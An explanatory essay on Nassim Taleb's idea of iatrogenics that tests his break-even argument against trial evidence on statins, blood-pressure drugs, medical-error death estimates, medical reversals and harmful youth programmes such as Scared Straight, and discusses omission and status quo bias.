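# Iatrogenics: Nassim Taleb's warning about harm done by well-meaning intervention

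## What iatrogenics means, and Taleb's argument from it

Iatrogenics, from the Greek *iatros* (healer), is harm caused by treatment rather than by the disease. Doctors have used the adjective "iatrogenic" for about a century. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a Lebanese-American essayist and former options trader, extended the word beyond medicine in *Antifragile* (2012), a book about things that gain from disorder. He applied it to anyone who intervenes in a system they don't understand, whether a government or an overprotective parent. Shane Parrish's blog Farnam Street then made it a popular rule of thumb for all kinds of decisions. Critics have since used it against foreign aid, organised charity and attempts to make artificial intelligence safe.

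It is easy to accept that people who mean well can leave others worse off and may never find out. Taleb makes the stronger claim that intervening in mild situations will usually do more harm than good. Whether he is right depends on the size of the harm, and there is now good evidence about that for two of his own medical examples.

### Harm, error and net loss

In medicine, iatrogenic harm is any harm that diagnosis or treatment causes, even if the treatment also does good and nobody made a mistake. It includes much more than the harm from error and negligence. For example, the right chemotherapy at the right dose can still make a patient's hair fall out. Amputating the wrong leg also causes iatrogenic harm, but that is an error, and a negligent one if the surgeon didn't look at the chart.

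Farnam Street's *Iatrogenics* has a good example of harm without negligence. In 1799, George Washington's doctors drained at least five pints of his blood when he was already dying of an infection. They were following the standard treatment of the day.

Ivan Illich, a social critic and former priest, broadened the meaning of the word well before Taleb. *Medical Nemesis* (1975) opens with the charge that the medical establishment "has become a major threat to health". Illich divided this threat into three levels. Clinical iatrogenesis is injury to patients from useless, unsafe or mistaken treatment. Social iatrogenesis is the spread of medicine into ordinary life, as people come to depend on doctors and drug companies that turn things like ageing into conditions that need treating. Cultural iatrogenesis is the loss of older ways of living with pain, sickness and death. Taleb kept Illich's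 suspicion of experts but replaced most of the sociology with a comparison of harms and benefits. Only clinical iatrogenesis fits easily into such a comparison.

In an answer to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Taleb called for "a rigorous study of generalized scientific iatrogenics", meaning the harm that science itself can do. He later defined iatrogenics in *Antifragile* as "damage from treatment in excess of the benefits", usually hidden or delayed. *Our iatrogenics problem*, The Week's reprint of a Farnam Street article, quotes this definition. Taleb's example is the removal of children's tonsils, an operation that helps some children while others go through it for nothing.

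So hair loss from chemotherapy is iatrogenic harm, but the chemotherapy counts as iatrogenics in Taleb's sense only if the patient would have done better without it. Taleb's 2018 paper on convex responses in medicine uses the term in both the gross sense, which counts only harm, and the net sense, which weighs harm against benefit. *Working With Convex Responses* (Taleb and West, 2023) also defines iatrogenics as a net deficit, then labels the harm alone "gross iatrogenics" in a caption. A reader who misses the switch can take evidence that a treatment has side effects as evidence that it does more harm than good, and much of the loose use of the idea comes from this confusion.

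Taleb and Farnam Street both misattribute the slogan *primum non nocere*, "first, do no harm". Taleb writes that it is part of the Hippocratic Oath, and Farnam Street credits it to Hippocrates himself. Versions of the Oath include a promise to abstain from doing harm, but they don't contain the phrase or put avoiding harm first. The nearest Hippocratic text is an instruction in *Epidemics* "to do good or to do no harm", in that order. The Latin phrase's earliest known appearance is in an 1860 book by Thomas Inman, who attributed it to the seventeenth-century physician Thomas Sydenham. The date matters because Taleb gives extra credit to ideas that have survived a long time, and by that standard a Victorian slogan deserves less credit than an ancient one.

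### From hidden harm to a break-even point

The argument starts from the idea that an intervention's benefits are easier to see than its harm. Benefits tend to come soon and be credited to someone. Harm often comes late, falls on someone else, or looks like bad luck, and Farnam Street points out that people seldom blame an intervention when the damage is delayed or could have several causes. Incentives also favor intervention. According to Sivers's reading notes on *Antifragile*, Taleb observes that it is much easier to sell what you did for someone than what you avoided for them, and that performance bonuses make this worse. An adviser with no "skin in the game", Taleb's phrase for a personal stake in the outcome, gets credit for success while others bear the consequences of failure.

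Taleb concludes that these biases nearly always favour action. That claim is too strong, because people also show omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal or greater harm allowed by not acting.

Hidden harm alone would only be a reason to look harder for side effects. Taleb's argument depends mostly on how benefit and harm change as a problem gets worse. He and Jeffrey West, a cancer modeller, draw the benefit of a drug as an S-shaped curve against the severity of the illness. The curve is nearly flat for mild illness. It then turns convex, which means that benefit grows faster than in proportion to severity, and levels off once nearly everyone who takes the drug gains from it. They draw the harm as a horizontal line, because a drug that damages the liver of one patient in a thousand does so whether the patients are slightly or gravely ill.

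Put the two lines on one chart and they cross. Written out, the expected net benefit for a patient whose illness has severity *s* is

*p*(*s*) × *B* − *H*

where *p*(*s*) is the chance that the drug helps, *B* is the size of the benefit when it does, and *H* is the average harm to each person treated. The break-even point is the severity at which *p*(*s*) equals *H*/*B*. Above it treatment pays. Below it the same drug, in equally competent hands, does net harm. Intervening without any idea of where that point lies is what Taleb means by naive interventionism.

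The crossing explains why Taleb and West call it a fallacy to extend a policy that works for acute cases to mild ones. The mistake is hard to notice because in mild cases the typical patient gets a small gain or nothing, while a rare patient suffers a large loss. Anyone who watches a handful of patients will probably see only the gains.

Taleb's second reason for distrusting treatment of the nearly well is evolutionary. If a simple chemical made healthy people better off with no hidden downside, he argues, natural selection would probably have produced it already. Severe and rare conditions are different, because selection has had little chance to act on them. Sivers records Taleb's remark that, of some 120,000 drugs, he could hardly find one that makes a healthy person unconditionally better. The argument has some force for performance drugs and tonics. It is much weaker for heart disease,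 the source of Taleb's best-known examples, because heart disease mostly kills people after they have had their children, when selection has little effect.

The last step in Taleb's argument puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to override a natural process. He tells of a doctor who insisted he put ice on an injured nose. Because the swelling was the body's own response, Taleb thought the doctor had to show that suppressing it helped, and he saw no convincing evidence that it did.

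In The Health Care Blog's *Why Doctors (And Everybody Else) Should Read Books by Nassim Taleb*, the radiologist Saurabh Jha argues that the more harm a mistake would do, the more evidence an intervention should require. When a patient is bleeding to death, the doctor should act without stopping to search the literature. A screening test for people who feel fine should require much more evidence, and a national guideline the most, because everyone who follows it repeats any mistake in it. Jha's example is the official push to treat pain as a "vital sign", which fed the American opioid crisis. This seems a better rule than a blanket presumption against intervening, and it is closer to what the break-even argument supports.

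### The blood-pressure example, with a harm filled in

Taleb's 2018 paper illustrates the benefit curve with simplified figures for blood-pressure drugs. The chance that a patient benefits is 5% when pressure is mildly raised, 26% when it is high and 72% when it is severe. Calculating the net result also requires a figure for harm. If, for illustration, each person treated suffers an average harm worth 10% of the benefit a helped patient receives, treating 100 mild cases produces five units of benefit and ten of harm. The last column repeats the calculation with a harm of 2%.

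| Blood pressure | Chance of benefit | Net result, harm of 10% | Net result, harm of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly raised | 5% | −5 | +3 |
| High | 26% | +16 | +24 |
| Severe | 72% | +62 | +70 |

Taleb is right in the 10% column that treating mild cases does net harm, and a doctor who reasoned from the severe cases would never suspect it. He is wrong about the mild cases in the 2% column, although the benefit curve is exactly the same. The shape of the curve shows that severe cases gain more than mild ones, but somebody has to measure the harm to find where treatment starts to do more harm than good. The same arithmetic can support treating more people as well as fewer.

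The ratio *H*/*B* also depends on who judges the harm and benefit, so two patients with identical symptoms can have different break-even points. A contributor to The Health Care Blog quotes Taleb's line that "we should not take risks with near-healthy people" and objects to outside experts deciding this for everyone. The contributor gives the example of haemorrhoids, where relief that looks trivial to an onlooker might be life-altering for the sufferer, who could reasonably accept a theoretical risk that Taleb finds prohibitive.

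### What trials found on statins and mild hypertension

Doctors prescribe statins to lower cholesterol in millions of people, many of whom have never had a heart attack or stroke. Taleb is very sceptical of giving them to such people. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Antifragile*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander explains that a healthy person has much more to lose from a drug than a dying patient has from an experimental one, so to justify a statin you must be very sure that it works and has no serious side effects. The cardiologist Eric Topol raised a similar worry at about the same time.

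The best way to find out whether an intervention causes an outcome is a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to receive the intervention or not. With enough participants, chance spreads age, diet and existing illness about evenly over the two groups, so researchers can attribute a later difference in outcome to the intervention. In a double-blind trial, neither patients nor doctors know who is taking the real drug. This matters a great deal for side effects, because someone who has read on the leaflet that a pill causes poor sleep may well start noticing and reporting bad nights.

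In *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels* (*Lancet*, 2026), Reith, Blackwell and colleagues in the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled individual records from 19 double-blind trials that compared a statin with a placebo. The trials followed 123,940 people for a median of 4.5 years. The team examined 66 undesirable effects listed on statin labels, excluding muscle problems and diabetes, for which earlier analyses had already confirmed a risk. Only four of the 66 were significantly more common on the drug. Two were abnormal liver tests, with a combined excess of 0.13% of patients a year. The other two were changes in the urine and fluid swelling, and neither showed a significant excess when the team compared stronger with weaker doses, which makes a causal link doubtful. The trials did not support a link with memory loss, depression,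 sleep disturbance or sexual dysfunction, all of which were on the labels.

These results let us fill in the equation. Reith and colleagues estimate that five years on an effective statin prevents a major vascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke, in about 1,000 of every 10,000 people who already have vascular disease. Among people at raised risk who have not yet had such an event, the figure is about 500, or 5%, which happens to match Taleb's figure for mild hypertension. Over the same five years, the statin would cause about five cases of serious muscle damage per 10,000 people, roughly 100 cases of milder muscle symptoms, mostly in the first year, and some extra diagnoses of diabetes, mainly in people already near the threshold. Most patients would rather have aching muscles than a heart attack, so for this group the harm looks much more like the 2% column than the 10% one.

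The trials may have missed a large harm that develops slowly. They lasted a few years, while people take statins for decades, and Reith and colleagues say they can't exclude very rare effects or ones that appear later. But the trials are unlikely to have missed a large harm that appeared while they ran. For a problem that affects 1% of the placebo group each year, they had about an 80% chance of detecting a 9% relative increase, before correcting for testing many outcomes at once. That increase would mean about 45 extra cases among 10,000 people over five years, compared with 500 prevented events.

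Taleb's doubt is more justified for people at low risk. The 500 figure applies to people at raised risk, and the benefit shrinks as the risk falls.

The evidence on treating mild hypertension has followed a similar course. In the year *Antifragile* came out, a Cochrane review by Diao and colleagues pooled trials covering about 8,900 people with mild hypertension and no heart disease. It found no clear reduction in deaths, and about 9% of patients stopped treatment because of side effects. Taleb's scepticism was reasonable on that evidence. Three years later, Sundström and colleagues pooled data on some 15,000 similar patients and found that treatment lowered the odds of stroke by 28% and of death by 22%, though the number of events was small.

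Then in 2021 the Blood Pressure Lowering Treatment Trialists' Collaboration published an analysis of 48 trials with nearly 345,000 participants. A reduction of 5 mmHg in systolic pressure, the upper of the two readings, cut major cardiovascular events by about 10%. The proportional benefit was much the same whether or not people had heart disease, and people whose pressure was normal or only slightly high at the start also benefited.

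If treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion, sicker patients gain more, as Taleb says, but patients with mildly raised blood pressure still benefit. A 10% cut lowers the risk by two percentage points for someone with a 20% chance of a heart attack or stroke over the coming years, and by half a point for someone with a 5% chance. Because the gain depends on overall risk, a 70-year-old smoker with slightly raised pressure may gain more than a healthy 35-year-old whose pressure is clearly high. Taleb's advice to "really ignore" patients who are not very ill therefore doesn't hold, though half a point is small enough that some people will sensibly decline the pills.

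Taleb returned to the mathematics with West in 2023. Their section on iatrogenics kept the crossing lines but left out statins and blood pressure.

### Subtraction, and when Taleb would intervene

Taleb's practical advice is to remove things before adding any. He calls this *via negativa*, after a theological tradition that describes God only by what God is not. Astral Codex Ten gives the example that you are unlikely to find a medicine as helpful as smoking is harmful, so it is better to work on quitting. Farnam Street's *Intervention Bias* similarly recommends considering whether to remove inputs or do nothing before trying something new. The reasoning is that a new drug or law brings unknown side effects, whereas removing a recent addition returns the system to a state with a long track record.

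This is a sensible way to decide where to look first, but it isn't guaranteed to work, because removing something is also an intervention. In 2012 and 2013, misleading claims circulated that statins cause side effects in about a fifth of patients. Reith and colleagues cite an analysis of British prescription data which estimated that more than 200,000 patients then stopped taking statins within six months, which could lead to 2,000 to 6,000 avoidable heart attacks, strokes and similar events over the next decade. Those patients were subtracting, but they were acting on an inflated estimate of iatrogenic harm, a danger the theory barely addresses.

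Taleb also warns against doing too little. *Taleb on Burkeanism and Non Naive Interventionism*, by the law professor Josh Blackman (2013), reproduces a passage of *Antifragile* in which Taleb writes that he is "equally worried about underintervention when it is truly necessary". He complains that people do too much where the benefits are small and the risks large, and too little in emergencies. He wants firm action to protect the environment and to limit the size of companies, the concentration of risk, and speed.

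Speed limits are the clearest example of this reasoning. Accident risk rises disproportionately with speed, so a limit removes a lot of danger with little downside, and the break-even argument favours the rule. Taleb compares this with Drachten, a Dutch town that removed its street signs and, by his account, became safer because drivers paid more attention. He immediately warns against generalising from Drachten to all rules.

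Taleb says he wants "a systematic protocol to determine when to intervene and when to leave systems alone", but he doesn't supply one in the passage. He lists cases and expresses a strong preference for acting against harms that are large and hard to reverse, a preference he takes much further in his later work on ruin and the precautionary principle. He is far from presuming that nothing should be done, and he predicts in the same passage that readers will misunderstand his message.

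### Farnam Street's stricter rule

Farnam Street correctly states the break-even idea that people should intervene only when the benefits visibly outweigh the negatives. A few lines later, the article gives "a simple rule" that is much stricter, requiring benefits "orders of magnitude higher" than the natural path of not intervening. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the plural means at least a hundred times higher.

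The break-even argument doesn't lead to the stricter rule, since the break-even point is where benefit equals harm, a ratio of one to one. Even severe hypertension, which Taleb himself treats as a clear case for intervention, fails the stricter rule. With 72 units of benefit, the ratio is about seven if the harm is 10 units and 36 if the harm is only 2, and neither is high enough to pass.

Perhaps the rule is meant to compare how people fare with the intervention and without it. That would make it even stricter. If more than one patient in a hundred recovers unaided, no treatment can make recovery a hundred times more likely, because the recovery rate would have to exceed 100%. The article supports the rule with the example that people won't switch apps for a marginal improvement. This fairly describes habit and the nuisance of switching, but it isn't evidence that staying with the old app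 is the better choice.

The argument rests on a sound idea. If harm is often missed, the recorded harm is probably too low, and a careful person will want some margin before acting. Someone who suspects that the true harm is three times the measured harm should want benefits at least three times the measured harm. Asking for a hundredfold margin amounts to claiming that 99% of the harm has gone unrecorded. That may be true of some untested policy with no follow-up. But after 19 blinded trials of statins in people at raised risk, it is not a serious possibility for the years those trials covered.

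## How often well-meant treatments and programmes do harm

Taleb's warning is about intervention in general, so it needs testing on many treatments and programmes, not just statins and blood-pressure drugs, which are unusually well studied. Some of the evidence people usually cite shows that an intervention left people worse off, some shows only that it did nothing for them, and some shows that doctors carried out a useful treatment badly. Only interventions that leave people worse off are iatrogenic in Taleb's sense, and these include useless drugs with side effects.

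### Deaths from medical error

Sivers records a claim from *Antifragile* that medical error kills three times as many Americans as car accidents do by doctors' own estimate, and perhaps ten times as many.

The "three times" figure probably comes from the Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human* (2000), which made patient safety a public issue when it was first released in late 1999. Its estimates of preventable deaths rest on two reviews of hospital records. In New York, reviewers examined more than 30,000 discharges from 1984 and found that 3.7% of patients had been injured by their care. They judged 58% of the injuries preventable, and 13.6% of all the injuries ended in death. Multiplying those shares by the 33.6 million American hospital admissions of 1997 gives about 98,000 deaths. A similar review of 15,000 discharges in Colorado and Utah gave a lower estimate of 44,000. About 32,500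 people died on American roads in 2011, the year before *Antifragile* came out, so "three times" matches the higher estimate.

In *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, Sox and Woloshin (2000) reviewed the studies behind the estimate of such deaths. They found good support for the injury rates, but less for the claim that half the injuries were preventable.

Makary and Daniel (2016), in *Medical error*, estimated a much larger number, 251,454 deaths a year, which would rank behind only heart disease and cancer. They averaged four estimates of the share of admissions that end in a preventable death, ranging from 0.38% to 1.13%, and applied the result, 0.71%, to the 35.4 million admissions of 2013. They thought even this total was too low because it left out deaths outside hospital and unrecorded errors. They also rightly noted that American death certificates have no code for medical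 error, so it can't appear in official statistics.

Makary and Daniel's average rests on weak estimates. Three of the four are based on a combined 35 deaths, and the fourth came from HealthGrades, a company that sells hospital ratings. Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2016), in *Estimating deaths due to medical error*, point out that the small studies had no stated method for deciding whether an error had caused a death. Suppose a patient with failing organs gets a rash from an antibiotic that the chart warned against, and dies a week later of organ failure. Giving the antibiotic was an error, but it probably didn't kill the patient. Two of the four estimates also came from Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65 and don't represent American hospital patients as a whole, since the most common reason for a stay is being born. About 700,000 people die in American hospitals each year, so Makary and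 Daniel's total would mean that error causes more than a third of those deaths.

Researchers who count preventable deaths directly get far lower figures. For *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015), trained reviewers examined deaths in 34 English hospital trusts and judged that 3.6% had at least an even chance of being avoidable. The same rate in the United States would mean roughly 25,000 avoidable deaths a year. *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (Rodwin and colleagues, 2020) pooled eight studies covering 12,503 deaths and estimated that 3.1% were preventable, or about 22,165 American deaths a year. Only about 7,150 of those patients would otherwise have been expected to live more than three months.

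These figures have problems too. Rodwin cautioned that the pooled studies came from Canada and Europe, and that hospitals may have become safer since the 1990s (Medical Xpress, 2020). Reviewers can also miss a wrong diagnosis when there is no autopsy. Healio's *Harmful diagnostic errors common among hospitalized patients* (2024) describes a study in which diagnostic errors contributed to 6.6% of hospital deaths. That would be about 46,000 deaths a year, although contributing to a death is a looser standard than causing it.

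At the high end, Scientific American's *How Many Die from Medical Mistakes in U.S. Hospitals?* explains how the toxicologist John James reached an estimate of 440,000 deaths a year. James extrapolated 210,000 deaths from a handful of studies, then more than doubled the figure to allow for errors the records don't show. By comparison, NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* puts American road deaths that year at 36,640, about a twelfth of James's estimate.

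| Estimate | Deaths from error a year | Multiple of 2025 road deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Rodwin and colleagues | 22,165 | 0.6 |
| Shojania and Dixon-Woods | 25,000 | 0.7 |
| Institute of Medicine | 44,000–98,000 | 1.2–2.7 |
| Makary and Daniel | 251,454 | 6.9 |
| James, upper figure | 440,000 | 12.0 |

So Taleb's range depends on the estimates with the weakest methods. For even "three times" to hold now, medical error would have to kill about 110,000 Americans a year, five times what Rodwin's rate implies. Reviewers surely miss some preventable deaths, but it's hard to believe they miss four out of five. Kiani (2026), in *We could cut 180,000 preventable hospital deaths a year*, still gives the figure of 250,000 deaths and ranks medical error as the third leading cause of death.

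Medical care injures patients much more often than it kills them. *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (Bates et al., 2023) found at least one injury from care in 23.6% of 2,809 admissions, and a serious, preventable injury in 1%. Seven patients died, one of them preventably, which is far too few deaths to extrapolate from.

We could learn little about whether medicine intervenes too much even from a perfect count of these deaths, because some result from doing too little. Hogan and colleagues counted deaths from omission as well as from action, and Kiani's list of causes includes missed diagnoses and "failure to rescue", when staff don't react to a patient who is getting worse. Patients who died from such omissions needed more intervention. Anaesthesia became safer because it was given more carefully, not because it was given less often. According to the Institute of Medicine, deaths fell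 from two per 10,000 anaesthetics in the early 1980s to about one per 200,000 or 300,000, largely because of better monitoring and written guidelines.

*The global burden of adverse effects of medical treatment* estimates 3.71 deaths per 100,000 people in the least developed countries in 2021, compared with 0.95 in the most developed, after adjusting for age. People in poor countries get much less medical care, so overtreatment is unlikely to explain their higher death rate.

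### When trials overturn standard practice

Trials of established treatments come closer to Taleb's question, because they compare a properly given treatment with doing less. In *A decade of reversal* (2013), Prasad, Cifu and colleagues read ten years of original articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Only 363 tested something doctors were already doing. Of these, 146 (40%) found the practice no better than a lesser one, a result now called a medical reversal. Another 138 (38%) reaffirmed the practice, and 79 were inconclusive.

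Several of the same researchers then widened the search to *JAMA* and the *Lancet*. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) identified 396 reversals among 3,017 trials, after dropping 19 that systematic reviews contradicted. That is 13% of the trials, the figure most people quote. But 1,373 of the trials tested new treatments, so they could not have overturned an established practice. Of the 1,644 trials that tested established practices, about 24% were reversals.

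The 40% and 24% figures cover only treatments that researchers chose to test, so neither is the share of all medicine that doesn't work. Researchers seldom spend years testing a treatment nobody doubts, such as setting a broken leg. Leading journals may also prefer results that contradict accepted opinion. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if they could document its use outside research, even if few doctors used it. Systematic reviews had confirmed only 53% of their reversals.

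A reversal usually means that the extra treatment was no better than the simpler one, not that it did harm. In one of the 2019 examples, people with wearable activity trackers lost less weight than people without them, which is a worse result but not an injury. HospiMedica's *Reversal of Established Medical Practice Common* (2013) gives two more serious cases. Stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, were no better than drugs for most patients with stable heart disease. Hormone therapy after the menopause, which doctors had hoped would protect the heart, was worse than no intervention.

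The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed that a standard treatment was killing people. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. The CAST researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

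CAST fits Taleb's account of hidden harm very well. Doctors could see the drugs working on a heart monitor. When a patient died, doctors could blame the disease, because people with damaged hearts often die. Without a comparison group, they could not have told which deaths the drugs had caused.

Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower its workload. Doctors prescribed them to nearly everyone after a heart attack, largely because of trials done before stents and statins became routine. In November 2025, Kristensen, Rossello and colleagues pooled five recent trials with 17,801 patients whose hearts still pumped normally. Over about three and a half years, 8.1% of those assigned a beta-blocker died, had another heart attack or developed heart failure, compared with 8.3% of those assigned none. The pills seem mostly useless for these patients, but not dangerous.

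A companion analysis in the *Lancet* found about 25% fewer such events among patients whose hearts had mildly reduced pumping. So the benefit depends on how sick the heart is, much as Taleb's break-even argument suggests, and on what other treatment patients get. The old trials may well have been right for their time, and the practice then continued after the conditions that made it useful had changed.

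### Programmes for boys at risk of crime

Social programmes seldom get trials as good as these, but one of the earliest such trials is still among the best. Richard Cabot, a Boston physician, started the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in the 1930s to prevent delinquency in two working-class Massachusetts towns. The researchers matched 506 boys in pairs by age, background and temperament, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair got help. From 1939 to 1945 counsellors visited the families of the boys chosen for help about twice a month. They arranged tutoring for more than half of these boys and medical or psychiatric care for over 100, and they sent about a quarter to summer camp.

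Joan McCord, a criminologist, traced the men thirty years later. About two-thirds of those who had received help said it had done them good. But records showed that the treated men were about as likely as the others to have a criminal conviction, and among men who had offended, the treated men were more likely to have done so again. The treated men also did worse on measures of alcoholism, serious mental illness and early death.

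McCord considered several explanations. The boys might have come to depend on their counsellors, or learned middle-class expectations that their later lives did not meet, or concluded that they must be the kind of people who need help. In *Cures That Harm* (2003), McCord put more weight on the boys' influence on each other. Among pairs whose treated boy went to summer camp more than once, those in which only the treated boy turned out badly outnumbered by about ten to one those in which only the untreated boy did. Boys at camp may have won each other's admiration with stories of misbehaviour.

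This is plausible, but the coin toss didn't decide who went to camp twice, and the boys whom counsellors sent back may have differed from the rest. McCord also compared the groups on many outcomes, so chance could account for some of the differences. Welsh, Zane and colleagues tracked deaths among the same men for 72 years after the programme and reported in 2019 that the two groups had died at similar rates, and that the treated men had no more premature deaths. The experiment provides very strong evidence that a generous, popular programme failed to prevent crime, but its evidence of lasting damage is weaker than most retellings suggest.

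The evidence of harm is stronger for Scared Straight programmes, in which prisoners shout at teenagers and describe prison life to frighten them out of crime. A 1978 documentary about Rahway State Prison in New Jersey made them famous. When the criminologist James Finckenauer tested the Rahway programme, 41% of the teenagers who attended went on to offend, against 11% of those who didn't. He assigned the teenagers at random, but the prison visits did not follow the assignment perfectly.

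Petrosino and colleagues later found nine trials of such programmes, with 946 young people. In the seven trials whose results could be pooled, the programmes raised the odds of offending by about 68%. If 40% of teenagers would have offended anyway, about 53% would offend after the visit. The trials were small and dated from the 1960s to the early 1990s, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the pooled result was clearly worse than doing nothing. Nobody has measured an offsetting benefit, so this is iatrogenics in Taleb's full sense.

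### Lilienfeld's list and the debriefing dispute

Scared Straight also appears on the best-known list of harmful psychological treatments, which the clinical psychologist Scott Lilienfeld published in 2007. He included only treatments that had caused psychological or physical harm to clients or people close to them. The harm had to last, since therapy often makes people feel worse before they improve, and independent researchers had to have replicated the finding. Lilienfeld accepted evidence from randomised trials and from sudden, dramatic harms, such as children's deaths in "rebirthing" sessions, in which therapists wrapped the child tightly to simulate birth.

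One entry, critical incident stress debriefing, shows how hard these judgements can be. Jeffrey Mitchell, a former firefighter and paramedic, developed it in the 1980s for emergency crews. A group meets soon after a traumatic event to discuss what happened and how they felt, in the hope of preventing post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). By the 1990s organisations were offering versions of it to all sorts of victims.

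Bisson and colleagues tested a single session of psychological debriefing on burn patients in a 1997 trial. Thirteen months later, 26% of the debriefed patients had PTSD, against 9% of the others. In a trial with road-accident victims, those who were most distressed at first recovered worse if they had been debriefed. A Cochrane review of single-session debriefing found no evidence that it prevented PTSD and recommended that compulsory debriefing stop.

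Mitchell and other defenders object that these trials did not test the method as he designed it. He meant it for groups of emergency workers, as part of a longer programme of support, whereas the trials studied injured patients who were mostly debriefed individually. The debriefed burn patients also had worse burns and more distress at the start, which could explain some of the gap. These are serious objections to the claim that debriefing causes PTSD, but they do much less to show that it works. There is good evidence that a single session doesn't help, and it is reasonable to worry that it does harm. Making a session compulsory is a bad idea when it has no demonstrated benefit.

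Williams, Botanov and colleagues re-examined the studies behind Lilienfeld's list in 2021, using statistical checks for errors, low power and fragile results. They found the evidence of harm mixed, partly because many of the studies were small. This doesn't show that the treatments are safe, since a small study can miss a real harm as easily as exaggerate one.

### The base rate of harm

To estimate how often programmes fail, we need to count all those that have been tested. Famous failures are a biased sample because people remember them for having failed. In 1992 the psychologist Mark Lipsey collected 443 studies of programmes for young offenders. The treated group did better in 64% of them, the untreated group did better in 30%, and there was no difference in the rest. But many of the differences favouring the untreated group were small enough to be chance.

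Welsh and Rocque (2014) used a stricter test. In 15 systematic reviews of crime prevention, covering 574 studies, they found statistically significant harm in 22 studies, or about 4%. If none of the programmes had any effect, chance would still produce about 14 such results at the usual threshold, so some of the 22 are probably false alarms. But many crime-prevention studies are too small to detect moderate harm. The true share of harmful programmes is probably between 4% and 30%, and closer to 4% if trivial harms don't count.

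Both counts suggest that programmes do no good much more often than they do clear harm, but that harm is common enough to check for, especially when a programme brings troubled teenagers together. Neither count supports presuming that programmes usually backfire.

Howick and colleagues (2022) examined 1,567 medical treatments in Cochrane reviews. Only about 6% had high-quality evidence of benefit on the main outcome, and 8% had statistically significant evidence of some harm. The harms could be of any size, so a treatment that caused one could still be well worth taking. But the 8% figure is too low, because the reviews had measured harm for only 577 of the treatments. Among those, the share with evidence of harm was 22%.

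## Foreign aid, effective altruism and the harm of doing nothing

Lipsey could count failures among programmes for young offenders because somebody had tested them. Most decisions about whether to intervene have no such test results to draw on, so people who favour holding back rely on a general argument about complex systems.

### The general case for holding back

In a 2024 essay for Econlib, Kevin Corcoran imagines being locked in the world's largest medical warehouse with a feverish stranger who can't communicate. Some drug on the shelves might help, but Corcoran isn't a doctor and is far more likely to pick one that hurts. He thinks policymakers are usually in this position, although he allows them the equivalent of first aid, such as enforcing laws against violent crime.

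The argument has three premises: nobody can foresee all the effects of acting on a complex system, there are more ways to damage a working system than to improve it, and the existing state of affairs has proved it can last, while the new policy hasn't.

The premise about foresight is true, but it applies just as much to doing nothing. Someone who can't predict what a drug will do usually can't predict what the untreated illness will do either. One of Corcoran's readers asked whether the American government should have refused to buy Louisiana or develop the internet, since no official could have anticipated even half the consequences. The same reader asked what medieval physicians should have done, given that people learn by acting. Those physicians could have learned much faster by comparing treated patients with untreated ones, but that would still have required treating some patients.

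The premise about damage holds for random changes to something that already works. A random change to an engine will probably break it. But people choose interventions for reasons, and they can drop the ones that fail. In Lipsey's studies, the treated group did better about twice as often as it did worse, which is hard to reconcile with the warehouse example. The premise also assumes that the system is working. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children, and there are several well-understood ways to reduce that number.

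Something can pass the test of time without being good for people, as malaria has for thousands of years. An old custom deserves more credit if people kept choosing it when they could easily have dropped it, because its survival then reflects their experience of living with it.

### Omission bias and status quo bias

Omission bias also pushes people towards inaction. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) summarises a 1990 experiment in which Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron demonstrated the bias. Participants imagined a flu epidemic that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. The researchers asked them for the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child.

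A parent who only wanted the child to survive would accept any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000. Most participants gave a number well under 9, and those who did so averaged about 5, so a typical reluctant parent would refuse a vaccine with a risk of 6 in 10,000 and accept a risk of 10 in 10,000 from the flu. Some would accept no risk from the vaccine. The reluctance shrank sharply when the researchers said that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of flu anyway.

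Many philosophers would object that killing is worse than letting die, so a preference for omission can be a moral principle instead of a mistake. That defence is fair when the act would harm one person to help another, but much weaker here, because the same child bears both risks. The participants were making imaginary choices, but Asch, Baron and colleagues studied real ones in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*. They surveyed subscribers to a magazine that had run articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine, and found that mothers who showed the bias were more likely to resist vaccination. The survey can't show that the bias caused the resistance, and the magazine's readers are hardly typical parents.

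Status quo bias is a preference for the present state simply because it is current. Bostrom and Ord (2006) describe in *The Reversal Test* two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the high-reliability customers chose their existing service, and only 6% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among the low-reliability customers, 58% chose their existing service and 6% chose the more reliable one.

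Bostrom and Ord's reversal test can detect this bias. Under the test, people who say that raising some quantity would be bad must also say whether lowering it would be bad. If they say yes, they need to explain why the present level is about the best, since most possible levels aren't. Bostrom and Ord designed the test for proposals to raise human intelligence, but it also applies to bed nets. Someone who thinks that doubling the supply of nets would do more harm than good should say whether halving it would do good. The present number comes from budgets and logistics, and nobody has a reason to think it is ideal.

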